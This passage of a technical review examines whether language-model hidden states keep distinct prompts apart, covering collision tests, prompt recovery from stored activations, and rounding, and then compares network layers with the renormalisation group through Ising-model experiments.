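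- Every parameter must start with a random value from a continuous distribution. Common software starts biases at exactly 0 and LayerNorm's scale factors at exactly 1.
- No two tokens may have exactly the same embedding, the list of numbers with which the model represents a token at the start. Swapping two such tokens would never change the state. Random initial embeddings make this coincidence impossible in theory.
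- The proof uses separate matrices for embedding the input tokens and predicting the next one. It does not treat models with tied embeddings, which use the same matrix for both, although its argument about untrained models never involves the output matrix.

The condition on activation functions is easier to meet. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, and all of them used analytic functions.

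The theorem sets no minimum distance between states. Two states that differ by 10⁻³⁰ count as distinct, so only measurements can show whether the differences are large enough to matter.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, a mixed text collection and Python code, and compared the last-token states of all roughly 5 billion pairs. They counted two states as equal if every activation matched to within about one part in 100,000, and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. The table gives the smallest distance between the states of any two prompts.

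| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B), 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

Small distances in the first layer are to be expected, because attention has had only one chance to bring in information from earlier tokens.

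A random sample mostly compares unrelated texts, which should be easy to tell apart. The closest pairs that Nikolaou and colleagues inspected in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were almost identical pieces of Python code, often differing only in blank lines at the end. They therefore also ran harder tests.

In an exhaustive test, they chose the ten prompts with the closest last-token states and added every token in the vocabulary to each. For Gemma 3-1B, this gives about 34 billion pairs of continuations per prompt, or 343 billion in total. Neither it nor GPT-2 Small produced a collision. However, the two continuations in each pair differ only in their last token, which feeds directly into the last-token state. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether prompts that differ earlier can collide.

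Nikolaou and colleagues also tested prompts that differed only in their earlier text. They took 10,000 Wikipedia passages of 50 tokens and added "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy" to the end of each. The next token was "dog" every time, so the models did not need the passage to predict it. The smallest last-layer distance between two prompts was 3.5 in Mistral-7B, 6.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 in Phi-4-mini. The final states therefore kept information about the passages even though it did not affect the predicted word.

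### Recovering a prompt from its states

If different prompts have different states, it should be possible to work backwards from the states to the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues did this with an algorithm called SIPIT, which needs the model's weights and the states at every position of one layer. It works as follows:

1. Try a token in the first position, run the model up to the chosen layer, and compare the resulting state with the recorded one.
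2. If the states match, keep the token. Otherwise, try another.
3. Move to the next position and repeat, with the recovered tokens in place.

This works because a token's state never depends on later tokens. For a 20-token prompt and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the algorithm needs at most about a million trials, although there are about 10^94 possible prompts. It uses gradients to try the most promising tokens first.

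SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, including ten random sequences of tokens. It took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. It also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from each of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, both run with 4-bit weights, after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that anyone who stores a model's internal states is in effect storing the user's text.

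A search can fail to recover a prompt that has not merged with another. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a different search on GPT-2's last-layer states. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when the search considered more candidate tokens, so most of the original failures were due to the search.

SIPIT uses the state at every position, so each state only has to identify one token, given the tokens before it. It does not show that anyone can recover a prompt from the last-token state alone. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that their theorem makes this possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Rep2Text* (2025) investigates how much of the text a single last-token state retains. Other methods use only a model's outputs. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing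 Next-Token Distributions* (2025), Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues recovered hidden prompts from next-token probabilities, and in one case raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

### Distances relative to the length of the states

Von Strauss found that the distances in the table grow with depth mainly because the states themselves get longer. Larger distances therefore don't necessarily mean that deeper layers separate prompts better. If two states each have length 10 and are 2 apart, multiplying every activation by ten makes them 20 apart, but the distance between them is still one fifth of their length.

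Von Strauss studied Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from a collection of 100,000 film reviews and web texts. The procedure for each layer was:

1. Find the distance from each prompt's last-token state to the nearest state of another prompt.
2. Take the value that 1% of these distances fall below. This is the margin.
3. Divide the margin by the average length of the states in that layer.

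The raw margins generally grew with depth, while the normalised margins stayed roughly level. By the normalised measure, deeper layers neither bring the hardest-to-separate prompts closer together nor move them further apart.

Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch. Its normalised last-layer margin stayed near its initial value, at about 0.2, throughout training. The random initial weights therefore already separated the prompts, and training neither separated them further nor merged them. Von Strauss did not compare the larger models with untrained versions.

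The raw margin is better for judging the effect of fixed-size noise. The normalised margin is more relevant to ordinary floating-point rounding, because rounding errors grow with the numbers being rounded.

### Rounding activations and rounding weights

Von Strauss found no two identical last-token states when the models ran in bfloat16. To test coarser rounding, von Strauss rounded each stored activation to a multiple of

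δ = 2R/(2^b − 1)

where b is the number of bits and R is the size of the largest activation in the layer. If R is 30, the step δ is 4 with 4 bits and about 0.24 with 8 bits. Activations of 0.7 and 1.5 then both become 0 with 4 bits, but about 0.71 and 1.41 with 8 bits. Von Strauss notes that a few unusually large activations can make the steps very wide for all the others.

None of the models had collisions with 8 bits, but with 4 bits Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 1,713 colliding pairs. Collisions were concentrated in the deeper layers.

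Von Strauss also derived a condition under which rounding is safe. Rounding moves each of a state's d activations by at most δ/2, so it moves the whole state by at most √d·δ/2. Two states cannot meet if each moves less than half the distance between them. Rounding therefore causes no collisions if

δ < m/√d

where m is the smallest distance between any two states. Llama-3.1-8B has d = 4,096, so 8-bit rounding is safe if R is below about 2m, and 4-bit rounding if R is below about m/8. To apply the condition, one needs the true smallest distance. The 1% margin is not enough for a guarantee, because some pairs may be closer.

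Nikolaou and colleagues, by contrast, found no collisions after rounding weights to 4 or 8 bits. The two results are compatible because rounding a weight changes the function that the network computes, while rounding an activation replaces a range of possible results with one value. Take a unit that multiplies its input by 0.73, and round to the nearest 0.5:

| | Input 0.9 | Input 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
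| No rounding | 0.657 | 0.73 |
| Rounded weight (0.5) | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| Rounded activation | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Rounding weights can still cause merging, for example by turning a small weight into zero. The theorem does not rule this out, because rounded weights no longer have a continuous distribution, so the absence of collisions in rounded models is an experimental result. Nikolaou and colleagues compared rounded and unrounded weights in three models, and rounding increased the smallest last-layer distance in all three. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 1.27 without rounding to 2.28 with 4-bit weights and 6.60 with 8-bit weights. These are raw distances, so longer state vectors could explain the increase.

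Von Strauss rounded copies of the states after the model had computed them. Later layers still received the original values, so the resulting collisions were also not merging inside the running model. The result shows what storing states with 4 bits could lose, but a model that rounds its activations as it runs would need a separate test.

### Long prompts that differ slightly

*Transformers need glasses!* uses the term representational collapse for cases where rounding makes two long, almost identical prompts indistinguishable. It proves that the last-token states of certain prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer, if information about token positions fades with distance. It also reports the effect in the internal states of Google's language model Gemma 7B.

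A simplified attention head shows how this can happen. Suppose the head averages all tokens equally, and each prompt is a single 0 followed by a run of 1s. The table compares prompts that differ by one extra 1.

| Number of 1s | Exact averages | Averages in bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 0.9091 and 0.9167 | 0.9102 and 0.9180 |
| 100 and 101 | 0.99010 and 0.99020 | 0.9883 and 0.9883 |

The exact averages always differ, as expected from the injectivity theorem. In bfloat16, the longer prompts have the same average, so any later layer that receives only this number computes the same output for 100 ones as for 101.

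Measurements on ordinary text don't show this effect. Nikolaou and colleagues found that distances in GPT-2 Small rose with prompt length at first and then levelled off, and von Strauss found fairly stable normalised margins between 16 and 512 tokens. But most of the texts they compared differ in many places, whereas representational collapse concerns long prompts that are almost the same.

Von Strauss found that the distance between two prompts' states, divided by the number of positions where their tokens differ, fell as prompts got longer. This is weak evidence of near-merging. Two unrelated texts differ at almost every position, so the ratio falls with length even if the distance between the states stays the same.

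### Similar tokens in the same context

States can also come close together when two prompts differ in a single token and the rest of the text gives no clue about which token it is. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) call this contextual collapse in *TIDE*. They put pairs such as "their" and "there", "1847" and "1849", or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" into the same template sentences and compared the states in a model with about a billion parameters. The average distance was close to zero in most layers and grew only in the last few. For pairs of numbers, it was still small in the final layer.

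These are raw distances, and state vectors are usually shorter in early layers, so vector length may explain part of the pattern. The later growth in distance also shows that the middle layers had kept the difference between the tokens.

Jaiswal and colleagues prove a limit on what one feedforward block, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, can do with such states. Let δ be the distance between two states, and let L be the largest factor by which the block can stretch a distance. Its two outputs are then at most Lδ apart. If a task needs the outputs to be C apart, at least one of them must miss its target by

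(C − Lδ)/2 or more.

For example, if δ = 0.01, L = 20 and C = 1, the outputs are at most 0.2 apart, and at least one is off by 0.4 or more. A larger L would solve the problem, but Jaiswal and colleagues argue that it would also amplify small disturbances in every other input.

They conclude that once the middle layers erase the difference between two tokens, later layers can never recover it. This is true if the tokens merge exactly, but their bound does not prove it for tokens that only nearly merge. The bound applies to a single block, and successive blocks can each stretch the difference further. If ten blocks each double a difference of 0.01, it grows to about 10.

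Their proposed solution, also called TIDE, gives every layer direct access to each token's identity through extra lookup tables. At 1 billion parameters, a version with eight tables predicted both rare and common tokens better than the standard model after the same amount of training. This suggests that later layers benefit from easier access to token identity, but the parameters added by the tables could account for some of the improvement.

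### When the tokens of one prompt become alike

A different kind of collapse happens within a single prompt. Attention replaces each token's state with a weighted average of several tokens' states, and repeated averaging makes those states alike. Nikolaou and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, who showed that in a network made only of attention layers, the matrix of token states approaches rank one doubly exponentially with depth. The rows of a rank-one matrix are all multiples of one another. With doubly exponential decay, the differences might shrink from 0.1 to 0.01, then to 0.0001 and then to 0.00000001. Residual connections and feedforward blocks counteract this in real transformers.

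Two prompts can remain distinct even when each undergoes rank collapse. If every token of one prompt ends up with the state (1, 0) and every token of the other with (0, 1), the tokens within each prompt are identical, but the prompts are easy to tell apart. A study of merging should therefore compare states between prompts rather than rely on similarity between the tokens of one prompt.

### Whether later layers can use the difference

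Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails to find information in a last-token state, the information is still there. This is correct for exact states, but later layers may not be able to use the information.

A model could read a prompt of exactly six digits and store it in a single activation, so that 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9 becomes 0.314159. Every prompt would then have a different state, but changing the last digit from 9 to 8 would change the activation by only 0.000001. Later layers would have to amplify this difference a million times to change the output by 1. In bfloat16, neighbouring numbers in this range are about 0.002 apart, so rounding would erase the last digit before later layers could amplify the difference.

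Recovering a prompt with SIPIT does not settle the question either. The algorithm can run the model many times and compare each result with the recorded state, but a later layer receives the state once and has fixed weights.

Two states can therefore be distinct without later layers being able to use the difference. To be usable, the difference must survive rounding and affect what those layers compute. A researcher can test whether it affects them by changing part of a state, as in the example of the boat photographs. The collision experiments make it very unlikely that a language model's states for a safety test and a real request are exactly the same, but this further test is needed to tell whether the model can act on the difference.

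## Writing a layer as a renormalisation step

A small difference between two states matters only if later layers can use it. Similarly, the renormalisation group (RG) in physics addresses which details of a system still matter at larger scales. Several researchers have written a network layer as an RG step, but they do not all mean the same thing by it. A row of spins, which can be solved exactly, shows what an RG step involves.

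### Summing out every second spin

In the Ising model, each spin s is +1 or −1 and interacts only with its neighbours. For a one-dimensional chain, the probability of an arrangement is proportional to

exp[K(s₁s₂ + s₂s₃ + s₃s₄ + …)]

The coupling K is the strength of the interaction relative to the temperature. The larger it is, the more often neighbours agree.

The RG step removes every second spin by adding up the probabilities of its two values. The spin s₂ interacts only with s₁ and s₃, so its two values contribute

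e^(K(s₁ + s₃)) + e^(−K(s₁ + s₃))

This is 2 cosh 2K if s₁ and s₃ agree, and 2 if they differ. A direct interaction between s₁ and s₃, of the form A·e^(K′s₁s₃), has the same effect if

A·e^(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and A·e^(−K′) = 2

Dividing one equation by the other gives e^(2K′) = cosh 2K, or K′ = ½ log cosh 2K, the form used by Gong and Xia (2022), in *Interpreting Deep Learning by Establishing a Rigorous Corresponding Relationship with Renormalization Group*. Since tanh K′ = (e^(2K′) − 1)/(e^(2K′) + 1), it follows that

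tanh K′ = (cosh 2K − 1)/(cosh 2K + 1) = tanh² K

The constant A does not affect the probabilities of the remaining spins.

The result has a simple meaning. In a long chain, tanh K is the correlation between neighbouring spins, and the correlation between spins two places apart is its square. Once the spin between them has gone, those two spins are neighbours. Starting from K = 1, repeated steps give:

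| Step | Coupling K | Correlation between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Removing the spins is the coarse-graining. The remaining spins are twice as far apart, and the rescaling makes this distance the new unit of length. The new chain is then the same kind of system with a different K, so the same formula applies again. The sequence of couplings is the flow. It approaches K = 0, a fixed point at which the spins are independent. The other fixed point is K = ∞, where all the spins are aligned.

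Whether a quantity is relevant depends on the fixed point. Near K = 0, K′ is approximately K², so a small coupling shrinks at every step and is irrelevant. Near K = ∞, the quantity x = e^(−2K) measures the distance from the fixed point, and each step roughly doubles it, so x is relevant. A chain that starts at K = 5 moves only to 4.65 and then to 4.31 in its first two steps, but it also ends up near K = 0. For magnets with a critical point, *An Introduction to the Nonperturbative Renormalization Group* identifies two relevant quantities at that point, the temperature and the magnetic field.

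Coarse-graining merges arrangements in the same sense that a network merges inputs. Removing four spins from a chain of eight leaves 16 possible arrangements, each of which stands for 16 of the original 256. But the flow describes how the probability distribution over arrangements changes, so knowing which arrangements merge is not enough to calculate K′.

### The mapping of Mehta and Schwab

In two or more dimensions, physicists usually have to approximate the renormalisation step. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (2021) notes that repeating the step amplifies any errors. Leo Kadanoff's variational RG introduces hidden spins, h, and links them to the original spins, v, through an adjustable function T(v,h).

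Let U(v) be the energy of the original spins, so that the probability of an arrangement is e^(−U(v)) divided by Z, the sum of e^(−U(v)) over all arrangements. The energy U′(h) of the hidden spins is then defined by

e^(−U′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(T(v,h) − U(v))

The step is exact if, for every arrangement v,

Σₕ e^(T(v,h)) = 1

This is the trace condition, which lets us read e^(T(v,h)) as the probability of h given v. In the chain, for example, e^T is 1 if h matches the remaining spins and 0 otherwise.

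A restricted Boltzmann machine gives each combination of visible values v and hidden values h a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)), where E is the machine's energy. Mehta and Schwab connect the two by setting

T(v,h) = U(v) − E(v,h)

Substituting this into the definition of U′ cancels U(v) and leaves

e^(−U′(h)) = Σᵥ e^(−E(v,h))

The right-hand side is proportional to the machine's probability of h. The hidden units therefore have the same distribution as the coarse-grained spins of variational RG. The trace condition becomes

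Σₕ e^(−E(v,h)) = e^(−U(v))

The left-hand side is proportional to the machine's probability of v, and the right-hand side to the probability of v in the data, so the step is exact when the machine reproduces the data distribution perfectly. Stacking the machines in a deep belief network corresponds to repeating the RG step.

The two methods differ in practice because real machines do not fit their data perfectly. Variational RG adjusts T to keep the free energy, −log Z, as close as possible to its value before the step. Training a Boltzmann machine instead reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and the model. This is the formula Song and colleagues used to compare the shares of generated digits, applied here to whole arrangements. Mehta and Schwab acknowledge that the two approximations are distinct.

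### The Ising demonstration

Mehta and Schwab also trained a network on simulated arrangements of a two-dimensional Ising model with 40 × 40 spins. The coupling was 0.408, just below the critical value of about 0.44, so large patches of spins tended to agree. The network had four layers of 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. Each layer was therefore a quarter of the size of the one before, the same reduction as replacing each 2 × 2 block of spins with a single spin.

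After training, each hidden unit depended mainly on a compact patch of the lattice, and the patches grew from layer to layer. The top layer's 25 units were enough to reconstruct the large-scale pattern of an arrangement, a 64-fold compression. The design did not specify which spins were neighbours, so the network learned this from the data.

However, Mehta and Schwab chose the layer sizes and added a weight penalty strong enough to prevent every unit from connecting to every other. Nearby spins are the most strongly correlated, so many methods that compress the lattice with few connections would probably find patches too. The researchers did not report the couplings between the hidden units, so the demonstration shows blocks like Kadanoff's but not an RG flow.

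Mehta and Schwab also designed a network by hand that carries out the exact calculation for the chain. Half of its visible spins have no connection to the hidden layer, and they note that the network therefore holds no information about those spins.

### Exact does not mean coarser

The derivation never uses the form of E, and Mehta and Schwab say that it holds for any Boltzmann machine. More generally, it holds for any model with hidden variables that reproduces the data distribution. If T(v,h) is the logarithm of the model's probability of h given v, the trace condition follows because these probabilities sum to 1 over h.

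Three choices of hidden variables for the Ising chain show how little this requires:

| Hidden variables | Trace condition | What they preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Every second spin | Satisfied | Half of the spins |
| A copy of every spin | Satisfied | Everything |
| Coin flips unrelated to the spins | Satisfied | Nothing |

The mapping therefore does not imply that hidden units are coarser than visible ones. Erdmenger and colleagues' objection that the analogy holds for any hierarchical statistical model rests on the same point. A restricted Boltzmann machine cannot make all three choices for every dataset, because it has no connections within a layer. Fitting the data exactly can require more hidden units than visible ones. Mehta and Schwab mention that a machine with N visible units may need as many as 2^N hidden units to match an arbitrary distribution, which is 1,024 for ten spins.

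Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, point out that in physics, any rule that assigns probabilities to the hidden spins gives an exact renormalisation step. But the step is useful only if the new energy is simple, with mostly short-range interactions between a few spins at a time, because otherwise the next step is harder than the last.

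### The dispute over the mapping

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argue in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016) that RG has little to do with unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in unlabelled data. An early version, by Lin and Tegmark, included a counterexample to the mapping. In it, the free energy stayed the same even though the hidden variables were independent of the visible ones and the model gave the visible variables the wrong distribution.

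Schwab and Mehta (2016), in *Comment on "Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?"*, reply that they never claimed that preserving the free energy was enough. Their original paper did say that equal free energies and the trace condition were equivalent, but they call this a typo. The trace condition is stronger, and the counterexample violates it.

For example, suppose two arrangements are equally likely, and Σₕ e^T is 1.5 for one and 0.5 for the other. The average is 1, so the free energy is unchanged, but the model now gives the arrangements probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The trace condition rules this out because it requires the sum to be 1 for each arrangement.

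The reply answers the counterexample as Lin and Tegmark stated it. But removing the term that distorts the visible distribution makes the trace condition hold and leaves the hidden variables independent of the visible ones, like the coin flips in the table.

Schwab and Mehta chose not to respond to the paper's other claims about RG and neural networks. One of these is that a coarse-graining rule counts as renormalisation only if the energy keeps the same mathematical form, so that only its parameters change and the rule can apply again. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of images in which the parameters y₀, y₁, y₂ and so on control the brightness and increasingly fine variations in it. Averaging blocks of b × b pixels gives

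yᵢ′ = b^(2 − 2i) yᵢ

With 2 × 2 blocks, each step multiplies y₀ by 4, leaves y₁ unchanged, and divides y₂ by 4 and y₃ by 16. After three steps, y₂ has shrunk 64-fold, so one can soon ignore every parameter except y₀ and y₁. Lin and colleagues call both of these relevant, although physicists usually call a parameter marginal if, like y₁, it neither grows nor shrinks.

Even a familiar rule can break this requirement. *Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* (2019) describes replacing each 2 × 2 block of spins with its average. The average can take five values, from −1 to 1 in steps of ½, so the result is no longer a lattice of ±1 spins. Replacing the block with its majority value avoids this.

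Lin and colleagues also argue that RG needs a target. To predict whether a liquid will burn someone's finger, one can discard its molecules' positions and keep the temperature, but predicting the path of one molecule requires keeping different details. In physics the target is usually large-scale behaviour, whereas a Boltzmann machine is trained only to reproduce its data. Lin and colleagues accept that what to call renormalisation is "ultimately a matter of semantics", and ask whether ideas such as fixed points give concrete insight into learning.

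Finding the same fixed point in both settings is not enough. Gong and Xia define a coupling for a network's output and prove that training can bring it to zero, the fixed point of the Ising chain. But they assume that the ideal weights are all zero, so the trained network gives the same output for every input. Their definition also contains an arbitrary function of training time, which they choose so that the coupling ends at zero.

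### Choosing coarse variables by what they reveal about distant spins

Koch-Janusz and Ringel give the network a physical target. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a small block of spins and treat the distant spins as its environment. Leave out a buffer zone between the two, so that purely local correlations do not count.
2. Choose the rule that turns the block into a coarse variable h so as to maximise the mutual information between h and the environment.
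3. Apply the rule to every block, then repeat the procedure on the smaller lattice.

A toy example shows how this differs from fitting the data. Suppose a block has three spins, a, b₁ and b₂, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. Spin a always equals a distant spin. Spins b₁ and b₂ always equal each other but are independent of everything else. The model has only one hidden unit.

| The hidden unit follows | Improvement in the fit to the block | Information about the distant spin |
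|---|---|---|
| a | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| b₁ and b₂ | 1 bit | 0 bits |

When a machine fits the block, its hidden unit tracks b₁ and b₂, because their agreement is the only pattern inside the block. The hidden unit therefore discards the only spin that matters at a distance, even though the fit is perfect and the step is exact by Mehta and Schwab's condition.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel found the same problem in a larger experiment. They used the dimer model, in which dominoes cover a grid with every point in exactly one domino, and added pairs of spins that fluctuated together but affected nothing else. Their method ignored these pairs and found the large-scale patterns that physicists had derived by other means. An ordinary restricted Boltzmann machine with few hidden units learned the pairs instead. With more hidden units, it also learned domino patterns, but not the ones that matter for RG.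 Koch-Janusz and Ringel concluded that training a network to recognise patterns does not generally perform RG, contrary to Mehta and Schwab's broader claim.

On the two-dimensional Ising model, the method reproduced Kadanoff's blocks. For a 2 × 2 block, the coarse variable depended equally on all four spins. Starting from lattices of 128 × 128 spins, Koch-Janusz and Ringel performed up to four steps and measured the effective temperature after each. Systems that started below the critical temperature became colder, and those that started above it became hotter, as RG predicts. The flow gave the critical temperature to within 1%.

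The correlation length, the distance over which spins are correlated, grows in proportion to 1/|T − T_c|^ν near the critical temperature T_c. They also estimated the exponent ν as approximately 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. For the one-dimensional chain, an approximate calculation favoured copying a single spin from the end of each block over taking a majority vote. This is the same kind of rule as keeping every second spin.

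Other work supports using mutual information. *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group* (2020) tested a separate RG scheme on a 4 × 4 Ising model and found that training also raised this mutual information to its maximum of 1 bit. *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information* (2021) reports an estimator that is 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and makes it possible to extract the relevant quantities.

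An RG scheme can coarse-grain without merging distinct inputs. Li and Wang (2018), in *Neural Network Renormalization Group*, built one from invertible layers. Each coarse-graining step turns a block of four variables into four outputs and passes one of them to the next layer. The network keeps the other three, so it can recover the original arrangement exactly. The variables passed up the network describe the input more coarsely, but together with the ones set aside they still distinguish every input. Li and Wang's layers also learn different transformations, whereas conventional RG repeats a fixed one.

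### Representation group flow

In *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), Roberts, Yaida and Hanin compare a different part of a network with RG. They fix the inputs and treat the weights and biases as random, which gives each layer a probability distribution over its units' values for those inputs. To get the next layer's distribution, they write down the joint distribution of both layers and sum out the earlier one. They call the sequence of distributions "representation group flow".

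For very wide layers, these are the normal distributions described earlier for random networks, and the same rules update their variances and correlations. The ReLU example, in which the correlation between two inputs approached 1, is therefore a case of this flow, with a fixed point at a correlation of 1.

Real layers have a finite number of units, n, which adds corrections of order 1/n. The most important one describes how the values of different units depend on one another. Roberts explains in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) that this correction grows in proportion to the number of layers, L, so it is relevant in the RG sense. The ratio L/n indicates its size. For 20 layers, the ratio is 0.02 with 1,000 units per layer and 0.4 with 50. The corrections also matter for learning because, in this theory, training does not change the hidden-layer features of an infinitely wide network.

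This flow loses information because summing out a layer discards that layer's values. It does not merge inputs, which stay fixed throughout. Two different distributions can lead to the same distribution at a later layer even if every individual network keeps all its inputs distinct.

Roberts and colleagues suggest that the flow gives a precise form to the familiar idea that early layers detect edges, middle layers detect textures such as fur, and late layers detect tails and ears. But these update rules describe random weights, before training has produced such features. Depth takes the place of physical scale, and Roberts also points out that a network's units have no positions in space, unlike the quantities in a physical field.

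### What corresponds and what is missing

The table compares the Ising chain with the three ways of relating networks to RG.

| | Ising chain | Stack of Boltzmann machines (Mehta and Schwab) | Mutual-information method (Koch-Janusz and Ringel) | Representation group flow (Roberts and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the step sums out | Every second spin | The visible units | The original spins, leaving one variable per 2 × 2 block | The previous layer's values |
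| What varies at random | The spins | The data | The spins | The weights and biases |
| Scale | The spacing doubles | None unless the data have one, as the Ising lattice does | The spacing doubles | Depth only |
| Locality | Only neighbours interact | Not required; it emerged in the Ising demonstration | Built in, because each coarse variable depends on one block | Missing in fully connected layers |
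| Rescaling | The new spacing becomes the unit of length | Missing | The smaller lattice becomes the next system | No lengths to rescale |
| Repeated identical steps | The same formula every time | Missing, because each layer learns its own weights | The same procedure, but it relearns the rule at each step | The same formula, if all layers have the same width and the same weight and bias variances |

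## Testing trained networks for renormalisation behaviour

The two-dimensional Ising model provides a clear test of the comparison with RG, because physicists know how RG changes its temperature. An RG step makes the system colder if it starts below the critical temperature, T_c (about 2.27 in the usual units), and hotter if it starts above. If a network trained on Ising spins performs RG, the temperature of the spin configurations it produces should therefore move away from T_c.

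### A flow towards the critical temperature

Iso, Shiba and Yokoo (2018), in *Scale-invariant Feature Extraction of Neural Network and Renormalization Group Flow*, tested this with a single restricted Boltzmann machine:

1. They simulated 1,000 arrangements of 10 × 10 spins at each of 25 temperatures from 0 to 6, and trained the machine on all of them without temperature labels.
2. They set the visible units to a new arrangement, sampled the hidden units, and used those to sample new visible units. They repeated this up to 1,000 times.
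3. They estimated the temperature of the resulting arrangements with a second network, trained on the same simulations to classify arrangements by temperature.

The temperature moved towards T_c, the opposite of what RG predicts. Arrangements that started at a temperature of 0 reached T_c after a few repetitions, and those that started at 6 took about 50. Arrangements that started at 2.25 stayed at that temperature.

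The direction also depended on the training data and the size of the hidden layer:

| Training temperatures | Hidden units | Where the measured temperature went |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 6 | 16 to 100 | Close to T_c |
| 0 to 6 | 225 or 400 | Past T_c to high temperatures |
| 4 to 6 | 64 or 225 | To high temperatures |
| 0 only | 64 or 225 | To 0 |

Iso and colleagues suggest that critical arrangements are special because they contain clusters of every size, so a machine that has learned the features of all temperatures would settle on arrangements that combine them. Their finding that the flow still went to T_c when they excluded the two temperatures nearest T_c from the training data supports this explanation.

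This flow goes back and forth between the same two layers rather than through the successive layers of a deep network, and the number of visible spins stays at 100. Repeated sampling takes any Boltzmann machine towards its own learned distribution, so a stable endpoint was to be expected. But it was surprising that the endpoint looked like a single temperature, and that this temperature was T_c.

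*Thermodynamics and Feature Extraction by Machine Learning* (2018) extended the experiment to Ising models in a magnetic field. In these models, the flow approached the arrangements with the highest specific heat, which is the energy needed to raise the temperature by one unit. The paper suggests, as an alternative to the RG explanation, that the machine may learn a property that happens to peak near the critical point.

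### A problem with the thermometer

The second network, which served as a thermometer, turned out to be the weak point. Veiga and Vicente (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine Flows and The Critical Temperature of Ising models*, first reproduced the flow towards T_c on lattices of 10 × 10 and 100 × 100 spins. They then removed the information that the machine would need to find T_c:

| Control | What the machine lacked | Measured endpoint |
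|---|---|---|
| Training on a mean-field model, where each spin responds to an average instead of to its neighbours | The correct correlations between neighbours | T_c |
| Training only on fully aligned and fully random spins | Any information about the lattice | T_c |
| Random weights, drawn again at every step | Any detailed learned structure | T_c |

The mean-field model has a critical temperature of 4 on a square lattice, so a machine that had learned the critical point of its training data should not have ended at 2.27. The third control used weights drawn from a normal distribution fitted to a trained machine's weights, which preserved only their average and overall spread.

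Veiga and Vicente attribute these results to the thermometer's poor resolution. They measured the magnetisation (the size of the average spin) of the final arrangements. On the small lattice it was about 0.65 after training on Ising data and 0.55 after training on mean-field data, yet the thermometer gave T_c for both. Any process that adds some disorder to aligned spins and some order to random ones can end in the range that the thermometer classifies as critical. The thermometer was trained on real Ising arrangements, so the value 2.27 came from that training rather than the machine's.

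### Correlations at different distances

Correlations between spins are a more detailed test than a single temperature. At T_c, the correlation between two quantities a distance r apart falls in proportion to 1/r^(2Δ), where Δ is the scaling dimension. Δ is 1/8 for single spins and 1 for the local energy, which depends on whether a spin agrees with its four neighbours. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the spin correlation by 0.84 but the energy correlation by only 0.25. The spin correlation is sensitive to large-scale structure, while the energy correlation is sensitive to fine detail.

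*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* measured the scaling dimensions of both spin and energy correlations in a machine with 100 visible and 81 hidden units. The spin correlations behaved as expected, with a scaling dimension slightly below 1/8 for arrangements with a measured temperature of 2.2 and slightly above it at 2.3. The energy correlations did not give a stable scaling dimension. The small lattice does not explain this, because simulated Ising spins on a lattice of the same size gave an energy dimension of about 1.02. The machine's arrangements therefore resembled a critical magnet at large distances but not at short ones.

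This analysis still relied on the thermometer to select the arrangements. Measuring the same correlations in Veiga and Vicente's controls would show whether the agreement for single spins depends on what the machine has learned.

### From one layer to the next

*Is Deep Learning a Renormalization Group Flow?* also tested whether each layer of a deep network performs one RG step. It compared a stack of two machines, with layers of 1,024, 256 and 64 units, with two steps of averaging 2 × 2 blocks of spins. In both cases, each coarse variable correlated mainly with a compact patch of the original lattice. These correlations quantify the patches that Mehta and Schwab had seen. However, a single machine that went straight from 1,024 units to 64 produced similar patches. On a larger lattice, some hidden units also correlated with several separate spots, a pattern that block averaging does not produce.

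Temperature gave a clearer result. By the paper's rule of thumb, each RG step should roughly double the temperature, and block averaging gave readings of about 2.3, 4.8 and 11. In a stack of three machines trained at T_c, the reading for spins at T_c stayed near T_c at the first hidden layer, jumped to a high temperature at the second and did not change at the third. The paper concludes that this casts doubt on the idea that layers correspond to RG steps.

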